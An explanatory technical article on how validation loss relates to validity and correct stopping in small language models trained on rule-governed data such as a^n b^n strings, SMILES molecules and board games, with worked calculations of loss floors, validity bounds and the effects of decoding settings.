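# Whether training loss tracks rule-following and validity in small language models

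## What training loss, validity and correct stopping measure

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens may be words or pieces of words, but they may also be chess squares, chemical elements or compass directions. Researchers often train small models on this second kind of material because it follows exact rules, so an ordinary program can check whatever the model produces. No program can do this for English prose. The usual training procedure does not use the rules and only improves the model's predictions of the next token. How closely the model follows the rules as its predictions improve is a separate question.

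"Small" covers a wide range. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer (the neural-network design behind current chatbots) whose layers have about 250 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in total. A full training run took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The molecule generator in *SMolLM* (Moku and Ju, 2026) has 53,000 parameters. *TinyStories* (2023) describes models with fewer than 10 million parameters that write simple children's stories, and also calls 125-million-parameter models small. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained an 89.3-million-parameter model on taxi routes. Rule-following studies usually start such models from random parameter values, with no earlier training on internet text, so whatever a model learns about the rules comes from the task's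 own data.

### Tasks with exact rules

A task is rule-governed when its rules determine which outputs are legal. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) wrote each chess move as a starting square and an ending square, so f1b5 moves a bishop from f1 to b5. Each move must be legal in the position produced by the earlier moves. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of text, such as CC(=O)O for acetic acid. Its brackets must balance, the digits that mark ring closures must come in pairs, and each atom must have a chemically possible number of bonds. In bracket languages, the only rule is that brackets must nest correctly, so with two kinds of bracket, ([]) is legal and ([)] is not. Vafa and colleagues used street directions in Manhattan. Each sequence starts with an origin and a destination and continues with compass directions,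 each of which must follow a street that exists at the current intersection.

A checker is a program that tests whether an output follows the rules of the task. The validity rate is the share of complete generated outputs that pass this test. Moku and Ju use the chemistry library RDKit as their checker and count a SMILES string as valid if RDKit can decode it into a molecule.

A still simpler language can be worked through by hand. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies strings of n letters a, followed by n letters b and an end token. The paper's grammar also allows the empty string, but the version used here requires n to be at least 1. The generator starts with one a. After each a, it switches to b with probability 0.3 and otherwise writes another a. After the switch, the rest of the string is determined,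 because the generator writes b until the counts match and then writes the end token. Three strings in ten therefore have n = 1, and the average n is 3.3.

| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| a a a b b b end | Valid |
| a a a b b end | Invalid: the end token comes one b too early |
| a a a a a a a … | Never ends, so there is no complete output to accept |

The letters in the second string form a legal beginning, so the only error is the end token, which comes too early. If the model had written a fourth b after a a a b b b, that b would be the error, and no continuation could make the string valid.

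### Loss and perplexity

For each token in the example strings, the model assigns a probability p based on the tokens before it, and the training procedure records a penalty of −ln p. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. These penalties are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The procedure then shifts all parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats. Mahajne and Moldwin ran 20,000 such steps, with eight sequences in each.

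Validation loss is the same average on held-out data, that is, on strings kept out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the held-out data, $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it in the same string.

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of the string a a b b end the probabilities 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The penalties are 0, 0.36, 1.20, 0.11 and 0.22, which total 1.89 nats, or 0.38 nats per token. Most of the total, 1.56 nats, comes from the second a and the first b, which the generator chose at random, so no model could have done better on average. This randomness sets a lower limit on the loss of even a perfect model, called the loss floor. Only 0.33 nats come from the last two tokens, where the rules allow one possibility and the model gave it a probability below 1.

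Many papers report perplexity in place of loss. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so a loss of 0.38 nats is a perplexity of about 1.46. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Loss and perplexity both depend on what counts as a token. Toshniwal and colleagues report a test perplexity of 7.7 per move for their basic model with the largest training set. A move normally takes two tokens, so this is roughly 2.8 per token.

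Chess also shows that a model can have a lower loss and still choose more illegal moves. In one example position from Toshniwal and colleagues, the player has picked up the bishop on f1, which has five legal destinations, and moves it to b5. A hypothetical model that gives each of the five squares a probability of 0.2 never proposes an illegal move, but its loss on the destination token is 1.61 nats. Another that gives 0.6 to b5 and 0.4 to g2, where a pawn of the same colour stands, has a loss of 0.51 nats, although it would choose an illegal move four times in ten. The loss depends only on the probability given to the move that was played, so measuring validity requires checking the model's move against all the legal ones.

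### Correct prefixes and the model's own output

During training and when validation loss is computed, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens. If it gives the fourth token a low probability, it still predicts the fifth from the true first four. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes this practice, called teacher forcing, as substituting true contexts for the model's own predictions.

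Several measures of rule-following also use correct prefixes. The next-token test takes held-out prefixes and counts how often the model's most probable next token is legal. Mahajne and Moldwin count only constrained positions, where the rules restrict the next token. In their sequences of numbers and plus signs, the token after a plus must repeat the most recent even number, if there has been one, and any token may appear elsewhere. Their rule error is the share of constrained positions at which the model's most probable token is wrong. The second bishop model would make no error on either measure, because its most probable move is legal, but its invalid mass, the total probability on all forbidden tokens at a position, is 0.4.

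The result of such a count depends on which positions it includes. In the a-and-b strings, the rules exclude only the end token after an a, but after the first b they allow only one token at each position. Lan and colleagues measure accuracy on that last, fully predictable stretch, including the end token. If the end token were left out, a network that always predicts b would score perfectly. With it included, that network still gets nine out of ten predictions right on a string with ten of each letter, even though it never ends a string.

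In free-running generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes this as a loop in which the model computes probabilities for the next token, chooses one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The model is no longer given a correct prefix, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token. In the theory of *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), the training loss checks predictions on true prefixes, while the final evaluation runs the model on its own. Errors can accumulate during generation, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that perplexity doesn't capture this accumulation.

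The taxi models all score 100% on the next-token test after rounding, though none is perfect. When Vafa and colleagues had the same models write complete routes between new pairs of places, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the next-token test on Manhattan taxi rides and again found 100% for every model, but it calls next-token accuracy a limited diagnostic.

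### Choosing tokens and stopping

The user decides how the generation loop chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are often adjusted first. The most common adjustment is to set a temperature τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens. At 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two tokens become about 0.74 and 0.26. Top-k sampling also discards all but the k most probable tokens. A validity rate means little without these settings. Moku and Ju drew 1,000 molecules per model at temperature 0.8 with k = 40, and about 95% of the strings from their 53,000-parameter model were valid.

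A language model also needs a way to stop generating, which is usually an end-of-sequence token. This token ends every string in the training data, and the output ends when the model produces it. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, point out that a model writing from left to right must therefore decide at every position whether to continue or stop. They separate the ability to produce the right content from the ability to stop at the right point, and note that models can fail for lack of the second alone.

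A model stops correctly when it produces the end token at a point where the rules allow the output to end. An a-and-b string has exactly one such point, and a taxi route may end only at the destination named at its start. A bracket string may end whenever all its brackets are closed, but it may also continue by opening a new one.

The decoding method can determine whether an output ends. A perfect model of the a-and-b language, whose probabilities match the generator's exactly, produces only valid strings under plain sampling, and only about one in 900 reaches twenty letters a. With greedy decoding, the same model produces no valid strings. After each a, another a has probability 0.7 and b has 0.3, so greedy decoding always chooses a and produces the third string in the table. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves more generally that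 a decoding method that discards some tokens at each step can produce endless sequences even when the model gives them zero probability. In practice, a length limit cuts the output off and leaves an unfinished string.

### An average and a verdict

Validation loss is an average over all tokens in the data. A string with ten letters a contributes 21 terms to that average and a string with one contributes three, but each has only one end token. In Moku and Ju's data, 20,000 molecules come to about 770,000 tokens, so end tokens account for roughly one term in forty. Validity is a yes-or-no measure of a whole output generated by the model, and one wrong token among those forty is enough to make the output invalid.

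A model can also have high validity and high loss. If it always writes `a b end`, its validity rate is 100%, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the second `a` of any longer string in the data. The model lacks coverage, which is how much of the set of valid outputs a model can produce, and in what proportions. Checking outputs one at a time cannot detect this.

In real training runs, training loss and validity often improve together. *Empirical Evidence for the Fragment level Understanding on Drug Molecular Structure* (2024) tracked both while training a 6.4-million-parameter model on SMILES strings, and the loss levelled off while the share of valid strings held steady above 97%. Someone who sees only the loss curve needs to know when a low loss on correct prefixes gives good reason to expect that the model's own complete outputs will obey the rules and end where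 they should.

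## Finding the lowest possible loss and what it guarantees about validity

A loss of 0.38 nats per token could come from an excellent model of unpredictable data or a poor model of predictable data. If we know the probabilities the data generator used, we can distinguish these cases by calculating the lowest possible loss and subtracting it from the model's loss. The difference, called the excess loss, sets a minimum on the share of the model's outputs that follow the rules.

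### Splitting the loss in two

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces a whole string x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. The expected loss per string is the average of −ln q(x) over strings drawn from the generator. Adding and subtracting ln p(x) splits it into two sums:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,[-\ln q(x)] \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\,[-\ln p(x)]}_{\text{entropy } H} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D}$$

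The entropy H depends only on the data and is the lowest possible loss. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D from the data distribution to the model, is the excess loss and can't be negative. Since ln z is never more than z − 1, −D is at most the sum of p(x)[q(x)/p(x) − 1]. This sum is the model's total probability on strings the generator can produce, minus 1, so it is zero or less. D is zero only when the model's probabilities match the generator's exactly.

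In the a-and-b language, the only random choice comes after each a. Its two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its entropy is 0.611 nats. Strings average 3.33 letters a, so the lowest possible loss is 3.33 × 0.611 = 2.04 nats per string. Counting the end token, the average string has 7.67 tokens, so the lowest possible loss per token is 2.04 / 7.67 = 0.27 nats.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest possible loss for this language as 2.94 bits per string, which agrees with the figure of 2.04 nats because a bit is 0.693 nats. Lan and colleagues report 0.358 nats per token for a network they built by hand to be perfect. Their grammar allows the empty string, which leaves the entropy per string at 2.04 nats but cuts the average length to 5.67 tokens. Abudy and colleagues also include a language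 in which an equal number of c's follows the b's. Its lowest possible loss is again 2.94 bits per string, because the c's make the strings longer without adding randomness. The lowest possible loss per token is therefore of little use for comparing tasks.

The same method works for other generators whose probabilities are known. If a program plays a board game by picking uniformly among the legal moves, the lowest possible loss at each position is the logarithm of the number of legal moves, and averaging this over many sampled games gives the overall lowest loss. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human chess games or a collection of drug molecules, so for these researchers can only compare two models' losses on the same data.

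The split holds for averages over the whole distribution, but loss on a finite sample can be misleadingly low or high. Abudy and colleagues started one search from a network that matched the a-and-b grammar exactly and let the search lower the training loss, with only a cap on the network's complexity. The final network's loss was 2.8% below the floor on the training strings and 13% above it on the test set. The test set contained every string up to a length limit, weighted by its true probability, because a random sample can miss rare strings on which the loss is high. The 13% understates the problem, because the final network gave some correct symbols zero probability, which made its test loss infinite until the evaluation replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹⁰.

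### A model that cannot count

Suppose a model has learned that b's follow a's but doesn't count either. After an a, it gives the correct probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. After a b, it can do no better than a fixed probability of stopping. A string with n b's has n positions that follow a b, and the end token comes at one of them. Since n averages 3.33, the best fixed probability is 1/3.33, or 0.3. The model's average loss at each of these positions is 0.611 nats, while a counting model's would be zero. Its total loss is 4.07 nats per string, which is twice the floor and an excess of 2.04.

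Its validity under plain sampling is also easy to work out. The model draws the number of a's and the number of b's independently from the same distribution, and the string is valid when they happen to match:

$$\sum_{n\ge 1}\left(0.3\times 0.7^{\,n-1}\right)^2=\frac{0.09}{1-0.49}=0.176$$

The model produces valid outputs 17.6% of the time. About half of those are the shortest string, `a b end`, which makes up only 30% of the real data.

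### From excess loss to a minimum validity rate

Write v for the total probability that a model gives to valid strings, which is its validity rate under plain sampling. For any valid string, q(x) equals v times the probability of x among the model's valid outputs, written q(x | valid). If every string in the data is valid, this can go straight into the formula for D:

$$D=-\ln v+\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x\mid \text{valid})}$$

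The sum on the right is another KL divergence, so it is zero or more. It follows that −ln v is at most D, and therefore

$$v\;\ge\;e^{-D}$$

D here is the excess loss per whole output. For the model that cannot count, D is 2.04 nats, so the guaranteed minimum validity is e^(−2.04), or 13%. The true figure is 17.6%. The guarantee is lower because only 1.73 of the 2.04 nats come from probability lost to invalid strings, while 0.30 come from valid outputs that are too short on average.

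A loss measured on correct prefixes can guarantee some level of validity in free-running generation because every prefix of a valid string is correct. The string's probability is the product of next-token probabilities at positions the loss already covers, so what the model does after a mistake does not affect it. The guarantee weakens as outputs get longer because errors accumulate. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens, which guarantees only 37% validity. Over 1,000 tokens, it guarantees less than 0.01%.

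A better proof would not remove this weakness. A model that puts 1% of its probability on a forbidden token at each of 100 positions, and is otherwise perfect, has an excess of 0.01 nats per token but completes only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its outputs correctly. For outputs of about 38 tokens, the average length of the molecules in Moku and Ju's data, guaranteeing 95% validity would require an excess below 0.0013 nats per token.

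The guarantee also depends on clean data. If 2% of the training strings break the rules, a model with zero excess loss breaks them 2% of the time. The guarantee also weights strings by how often they occur. The best network that Lan and colleagues trained matched the training loss of their hand-built network to three digits (0.358), but it began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73. The generator reaches that length about once in 200 billion strings, so the fault barely changes the loss or the sampled validity rate. On a test that weighted all lengths up to 1,500 equally, the trained network scored 77.3% and the hand-built one scored 100%.

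### Why high validity does not imply low loss

Full validity removes only the first term of D, and the second can still be arbitrarily large. The model that only writes "a b end" is one example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives two more: a model that always answers "I don't know" and one that recites random passages from an error-free training set.

Less extreme failures are harder to notice. The third model below counts perfectly but switches from a to b with probability 0.6, so its strings are too short. The fourth has the right mix of lengths but adds an extra b 46% of the time once the letters balance.

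| Model of the a-and-b language | Loss per string (nats) | Guaranteed validity | Actual validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Cannot count | 4.07 | 13% | 17.6% |
| Counts, but strings too short | 2.65 | 54% | 100% |
| Right lengths, surplus b | 2.65 | 54% | 54% |

The last two have the same loss, so no formula that uses only the loss could tell them apart, even though one of them breaks the rules in almost half its outputs.

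### Other decoding methods

The guarantee applies to strings sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. It does not extend to greedy decoding, which produces a single string, because a bound on the total probability of all valid strings doesn't determine whether that particular string is valid. With the perfect a-and-b model, greedy decoding produces a string that never ends. For a related reason, Abudy and colleagues decline to score networks by their most probable token. A network can get every such prediction right with the wrong probabilities, and a network with exactly the right probabilities can still mispredict the next symbol where the grammar allows more than one.

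Temperature and top-k sampling change the model's output distribution and its loss, so an evaluator who wants a guarantee for them has to recompute the loss from the adjusted probabilities. If top-k sampling discards a token that occurs in the data, that loss is infinite and the guaranteed validity falls to zero. Lowering the temperature can reduce validity. At a temperature of 0.8, the model that cannot count writes longer strings, which are harder to match by chance, and its validity drops from 17.6% to 14.8%.

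The effect of temperature also depends on whether it is applied to bytes or tokens. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model complete programming exercises at temperature 0.7. When they applied the temperature to each byte (roughly one English letter), 81% of the solutions passed the tests, compared with 79% when they applied it to each token.

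### Masking forbidden tokens

An evaluator who knows which tokens are legal at every position can measure how much of the loss comes from illegal ones. The evaluator sets the probabilities of the illegal tokens to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1, and computes the loss again. If the illegal tokens at a position have total probability m, rescaling divides the probability of every legal token by 1 − m, so the loss there falls by exactly −ln(1 − m), which is roughly m when m is small.

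In the bishop example, masking cuts the loss from 0.51 nats to zero for the model that assigned probability to an illegal move, but leaves it at 1.61 nats for the model that assigned probability only to legal squares.

Masking illegal tokens also turns the model that cannot count into the perfect one, because only one token is legal at each position after the first b. Masking therefore attributes all 2.04 nats of the model's excess loss to probability on illegal tokens, while the earlier calculation attributed only 1.73 nats to invalid strings. The figures differ because masking corrects each step, so long strings continue to their proper end, whereas discarding invalid strings after they are finished leaves mostly short ones. Hayase and colleagues likewise treat step-by-step masking as an approximation to requiring the whole sequence to be valid.

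Their paper reports measured values for OLMo2, a family of openly released language models, but the rule it tests is about text encoding. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, encodes any given text in one fixed way. OLMo2's tokenizer has a single token for "world" with its leading space, so it never splits the word into "wor" and "ld", but a model can still write that pair. The test turns the model's tokens back into text, encodes the text again and checks whether the same tokens come out.

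Masking every next token that would fail this check lowered the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by 0.00029 nats per byte, from 1.056, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.00021, from 0.792. Invalid encodings therefore account for less than 0.03% of the loss in both models.

Small amounts also add up here. At about 4.5 characters per token, the smaller model's figure is roughly 0.0013 nats per token. If that rate held in text the model wrote itself, as few as 27% of 1,000-token texts could be free of invalid encodings. Researchers disagree about how much this matters over whole sequences. Hayase and colleagues note that Chirkova and colleagues (2023) found the total probability of invalid encodings negligible, while Geh and colleagues (2024) and Vieira and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite.

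### When the number of legal moves varies

In many games the number of legal moves changes from turn to turn, and the loss floor changes with it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) faced this problem in *MetaOthello*, where they trained transformers on variants of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. The program that generated their games chose uniformly among the legal moves. When seven moves are legal, the floor is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, so a loss of 2.0 is close to perfect. When only one move is legal, the floor is zero, and a loss of 2.0 means the model gave that move a probability of 0.135. Some variants offer more moves on average than others, so raw losses aren't comparable across variants either.

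Their alpha-score corrects for both the floor and the difficulty of guessing:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

P is the true distribution of the next move, Q is the model's, and U gives equal probability to all moves, legal or not. The numerator is the model's excess loss, and the denominator is a random guesser's. Alpha is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a random guesser, and negative for a model that does worse than random. With 65 possible moves, a loss of 2.0 nats gives an alpha of 0.98 when seven moves are legal and 0.52 when the move is forced.

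Computing the score requires the true distribution P. When the training data mix two games, an opening may be legal in both, so P depends on how likely each game is given the moves so far. Suppose games A and B each allow 4 first moves, but A then allows 5 second moves and B allows 10. If every legal move is equally likely, a two-move opening that is legal in both has a probability of 1/20 in A and 1/40 in B. If the data contain both games equally, A is therefore twice as likely as B, and P weights A's next-move distribution by 2/3 and B's by 1/3.

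Average alpha-scores ranged from 0.983 to 0.997 across all the models and games, with one training run per model. Even with scores this close to 1, some games may contain illegal moves. If ten moves were legal at every turn, an alpha of 0.995 would mean an excess loss of about 0.009 nats per move, which guarantees only that at least 57% of 60-move games are fully legal. The actual share could be much higher, because alpha also falls when a model gives some legal moves higher probability than others. Distinguishing this from illegal moves requires masking or a checker.

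### The Is-It-Valid bound

The guarantee e^(−D) caps the error rate from above. Kalai and colleagues bound it from below, with an argument that turns a language model into a classifier. They take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into valid strings V and errors E, with training data drawn only from V. The classifier has to label strings from a test in which half are drawn from the data and half are errors picked uniformly at random. It labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the classifier mislabels a share err_iiv of the test, the model's own error rate satisfies

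$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's outputs that lie above the threshold and the share of real data that do. Training tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of all strings above the threshold together. If the slope were not zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end training with δ near zero.

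The model that cannot count gives an example, restricted here to strings of 1 to 20 a's followed by 1 to 20 b's. Of these 400 strings, 20 are valid and 380 are errors. The classifier accepts strings whose probability under the model exceeds 1/380, which are those of at most eleven letters. It therefore rejects the valid strings with more than five a's, which are 17% of the data, and accepts 50 of the 380 errors, so it mislabels 15% of the test. The ratio |V|/|E| is 0.05 and δ is 0.06, so by the bound at least 19% of the model's outputs are errors. The upper limit from the other guarantee is 87%, and the true figure is 82%. The lower bound is loose because errors picked uniformly are mostly long strings, which are easy to reject, while the model's own errors are mostly short near misses.

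The bound is tighter when a model cannot represent the distinction. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after either prompt. If those are the only two answers and the prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. When a model can learn the rule, the classifier's error can approach zero, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero.

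The result grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which deals with arbitrary facts that have no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. It also points out that a model that gives every string some probability must sometimes produce an invalid one. This simpler point applies to rule-governed tasks. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier bound is informative only if the model is calibrated and the probability of facts absent from the training data exceeds an error term.

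Kalai and colleagues limit their claim to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) reports disagreement over what counts as a hallucination, which would make the boundary between V and E unclear. In a task with exact rules, the checker determines whether an output belongs to V or E.

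The bound holds whether or not a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as many now do, because it uses only the probabilities of the outputs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a blog post by Galileo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, wrongly objects that the bound assumes models go straight from input to output. Intermediate steps can still lower the error rate by making the model better at telling valid outputs from invalid ones. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, correctly answered 1.

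## Measuring how many complete outputs are valid

When nobody knows the data's true probabilities, as with drug molecules, the loss can't guarantee a validity rate. The evaluator has to generate complete outputs with the model and count how many the checker accepts.

### Generating, checking and sorting failures

The evaluator fixes the decoding settings, has the model generate a set number of outputs from the start marker alone, and runs the checker on all of them. An output that reaches the length limit without an end token counts as a failure. Repeated outputs stay in the count, because the validity rate estimates the chance that the next output will be valid.

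Sorting the failures shows which rules the model breaks. In *UnCorrupt SMILES*, Schoenmaker, Béquignon and colleagues (2023) drew a million strings from each of four molecule generators. They used RDKit's error messages to sort the invalid strings into six types: general syntax errors, unclosed rings, unmatched parentheses, a second bond between the same two atoms, atoms with too many bonds, and aromaticity errors, where the string marks atoms as part of a benzene-like ring that can't exist. Two of the generators were recurrent networks, which write one token at a time as transformers do. Of their strings, 5.7% and 4.7% were invalid, and most of these had correct grammar but described impossible chemistry. A variational autoencoder, which turns points in a continuous space into strings, produced 88.9% invalid strings, and a larger share of its failures were grammar errors.

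RDKit reports only the first error it finds, and it can't check the chemistry of a string it can't parse. A string with both an unclosed bracket and a carbon with five bonds therefore counts only as a bracket error. A model that stops making bracket errors may appear to make more chemical errors because more of its strings reach the chemical check.

### How small errors add up

Let ε be the probability that the model's next token makes a valid output impossible, given that the tokens so far could still lead to one. The output is valid only if every token avoids this. If ε is the same at every position and the output has n tokens, the probabilities multiply:

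$$v=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The formula also works in reverse, converting a validity rate into an error rate per token. Moku and Ju's 53,000-parameter model produced 95.3% valid molecules. At about 38.5 tokens per molecule, that is an error rate of 0.125%, or one token in 800 that makes the molecule invalid. A standard transformer with ten times as many parameters produced 87.6% valid molecules, which corresponds to one such token in 290. Rounded to the nearest per cent, per-token accuracy would be 100% for both models. On outputs ten times as long, the same error rates would leave 62% of the first model's outputs valid and 27% of the second's.

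Such projections depend on ε being constant, which it rarely is, because some strings are riskier than others. Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, found that invalid strings are longer than valid ones and that their tokens have a higher average loss under the model that wrote them. Errors therefore cluster in strings where the model was choosing unlikely tokens. Suppose half of a model's strings have no risk of error and the other half have a 0.25% risk per token. At 38.5 tokens, its validity is 95.4%, almost the same as for a model with a 0.125% risk per token in every string. At 385 tokens, its validity is 69%, compared with 62% for the constant-risk model, because the safe half stays valid at any length.

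The risk of error also varies within a string. If a molecule has only five positions where the model is likely to go wrong, a validity of 95.3% means an error rate of about 1% at each of the five. Adding rings would then lower validity a lot, while lengthening a plain carbon chain would barely change it. A projection based only on token count overestimates validity if longer outputs also have more brackets and rings open at once.

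Some errors have no definite position until the output ends. In the string C1CCCCC, the digit 1 opens a ring and nothing has closed it yet, but later tokens still could. The string becomes invalid only if the model stops there, so the error falls on the end token, even though the ring opened six tokens earlier.

Measuring ε on held-out prefixes and applying the formula avoids generating outputs, but it overstates validity if the model makes more errors after its own prefixes. Held-out prefixes come from real data, while the model's own can be legal and still unlike anything in that data. Plotting the measured validity rate against output length is safer than extrapolating from one average.

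### A molecule generator with 53,000 parameters

An ordinary transformer passes each token through a stack of blocks, each with its own parameters. Moku and Ju instead ran a single block eight times, which gives the depth of eight blocks with the parameters of one. They trained on ZINC-250K, a collection of 249,455 drug-like molecules, and wrote each molecule in ten different ways, since one molecule has many correct SMILES spellings.

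The main comparison is between this model, with 95.3% validity, and a 527,000-parameter GPT, the standard transformer design, with 87.6%. That GPT was a fairly weak baseline because it had only two attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, while the small model had four. Moku and Ju also trained a 419,000-parameter GPT with two heads and with four, and its validity rose from 84.8% to 91.6%. A 403,000-parameter GPT with four heads and newer components reached 94.4%. The small model has about an eighth as many parameters as that GPT, but its validity is only 0.9 points higher.

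Running the block repeatedly clearly matters. Moku and Ju trained separate models with the same 206,000 parameters and different numbers of passes, and assigned each invalid molecule to one type of failure:

| Passes | Valid | Brackets | Rings | Valence | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
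| 8 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Valence errors are atoms with an impossible number of bonds. Moku and Ju conclude that the model resolves brackets first, then rings, then valence. The table supports this only loosely, because all three error types fall steeply with the second pass. The table also understates how prone the one-pass model is to valence errors. Of its strings, 64% had no bracket or ring error, and almost half of those had a valence error.

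A single trained eight-pass model provides better evidence for the order. Moku and Ju generated molecules from its predictions after each pass. Bracket errors fell below 5% at the third pass, ring errors at the fifth and valence errors at the sixth. Valence errors first rose from 11.6% after one pass to 23.3% after three, probably because more strings passed the earlier checks and reached the valence check.

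Neither the main text nor the appendices give a validation loss for any of these models, so it is unclear whether the 53,000-parameter model also predicts held-out tokens better than the GPT it beats on validity.

One of their experiments shows how validity changes with the training objective. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every token, as well as or instead of the token that actually occurs. The teacher was a GPT with 98.5% validity. A 206,000-parameter student trained only on the actual tokens reached 98.1%. Training on an equal mixture of the two signals gave 91.9%, and training on the teacher's probabilities alone gave 89.3%.

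Moku and Ju's explanation is that matching the teacher's probabilities spreads the student's probability onto invalid tokens. Every token in a valid training string is valid, but the teacher gives some probability to invalid tokens too. They also used a temperature of 2 in distillation, which raises a teacher's probability of 0.0001 to roughly 0.01 when one other token has nearly all the rest, so invalid tokens have more influence on training. The teacher's quality made little difference. A 3.2-million-parameter teacher with 99.4% validity produced a student with 89.9%, and a 206,000-parameter model distilled from another of the same kind reached 90.4%. This fits the explanation, but Moku and Ju don't report how much probability the student gives to invalid tokens, which would test it directly. Most of these results also come from a single training run.

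### The effect of decoding settings

Validation loss uses the model's unadjusted probabilities, so it stays the same whatever decoding settings the user chooses. The validity rate does not. Take a model whose outputs each contain ten risky positions, with 99% of the probability on the one legal token and 1% on a forbidden one. At temperature 1, the model completes 0.99¹⁰ of its outputs correctly, or 90.4%. Other temperatures change the 1%:

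| Temperature | Forbidden token | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.32% | 96.9% |
| 1.0 | 1.00% | 90.4% |
| 1.2 | 2.13% | 80.7% |

Lower temperatures help here because the forbidden token is the less likely one. The a-and-b model that could not count is an exception, because a lower temperature made its strings longer, so their numbers of a's and b's were less likely to match by chance.

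Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, measured the effects of sampling settings across about a billion generated molecules. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased variety and reduced validity. Top-k sampling with k = 3 gave valid but repetitive molecules, while k of 5 or more gave results close to plain sampling. Top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, similarly gave repetitive molecules at p of 0.9 or below and results close to plain sampling above that.

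The reason is the small vocabulary. Their models chose among 33 tokens, and usually only a few had much probability, so a loose cutoff removed almost nothing. Moku and Ju found the same with k = 40, which keeps 40 of 50 tokens. At temperatures of 0.8 and below, removing the cutoff left the generated molecules exactly the same, so only the temperature had any effect of the two settings behind the 95.3%.

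Two validity rates measured at different temperatures are weak evidence of which model is better. Moku and Ju therefore repeated one comparison at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.2, with and without cutoffs, and their 206,000-parameter model did better than the 403,000-parameter GPT in every case.

### Masks, safe notations and repair

Users can force valid output with constrained decoding, which masks the forbidden tokens at every step of generation and samples from the rest. If the program that supplies the legal tokens is correct and never leads into a dead end, every finished output is valid, whatever the model has learned.

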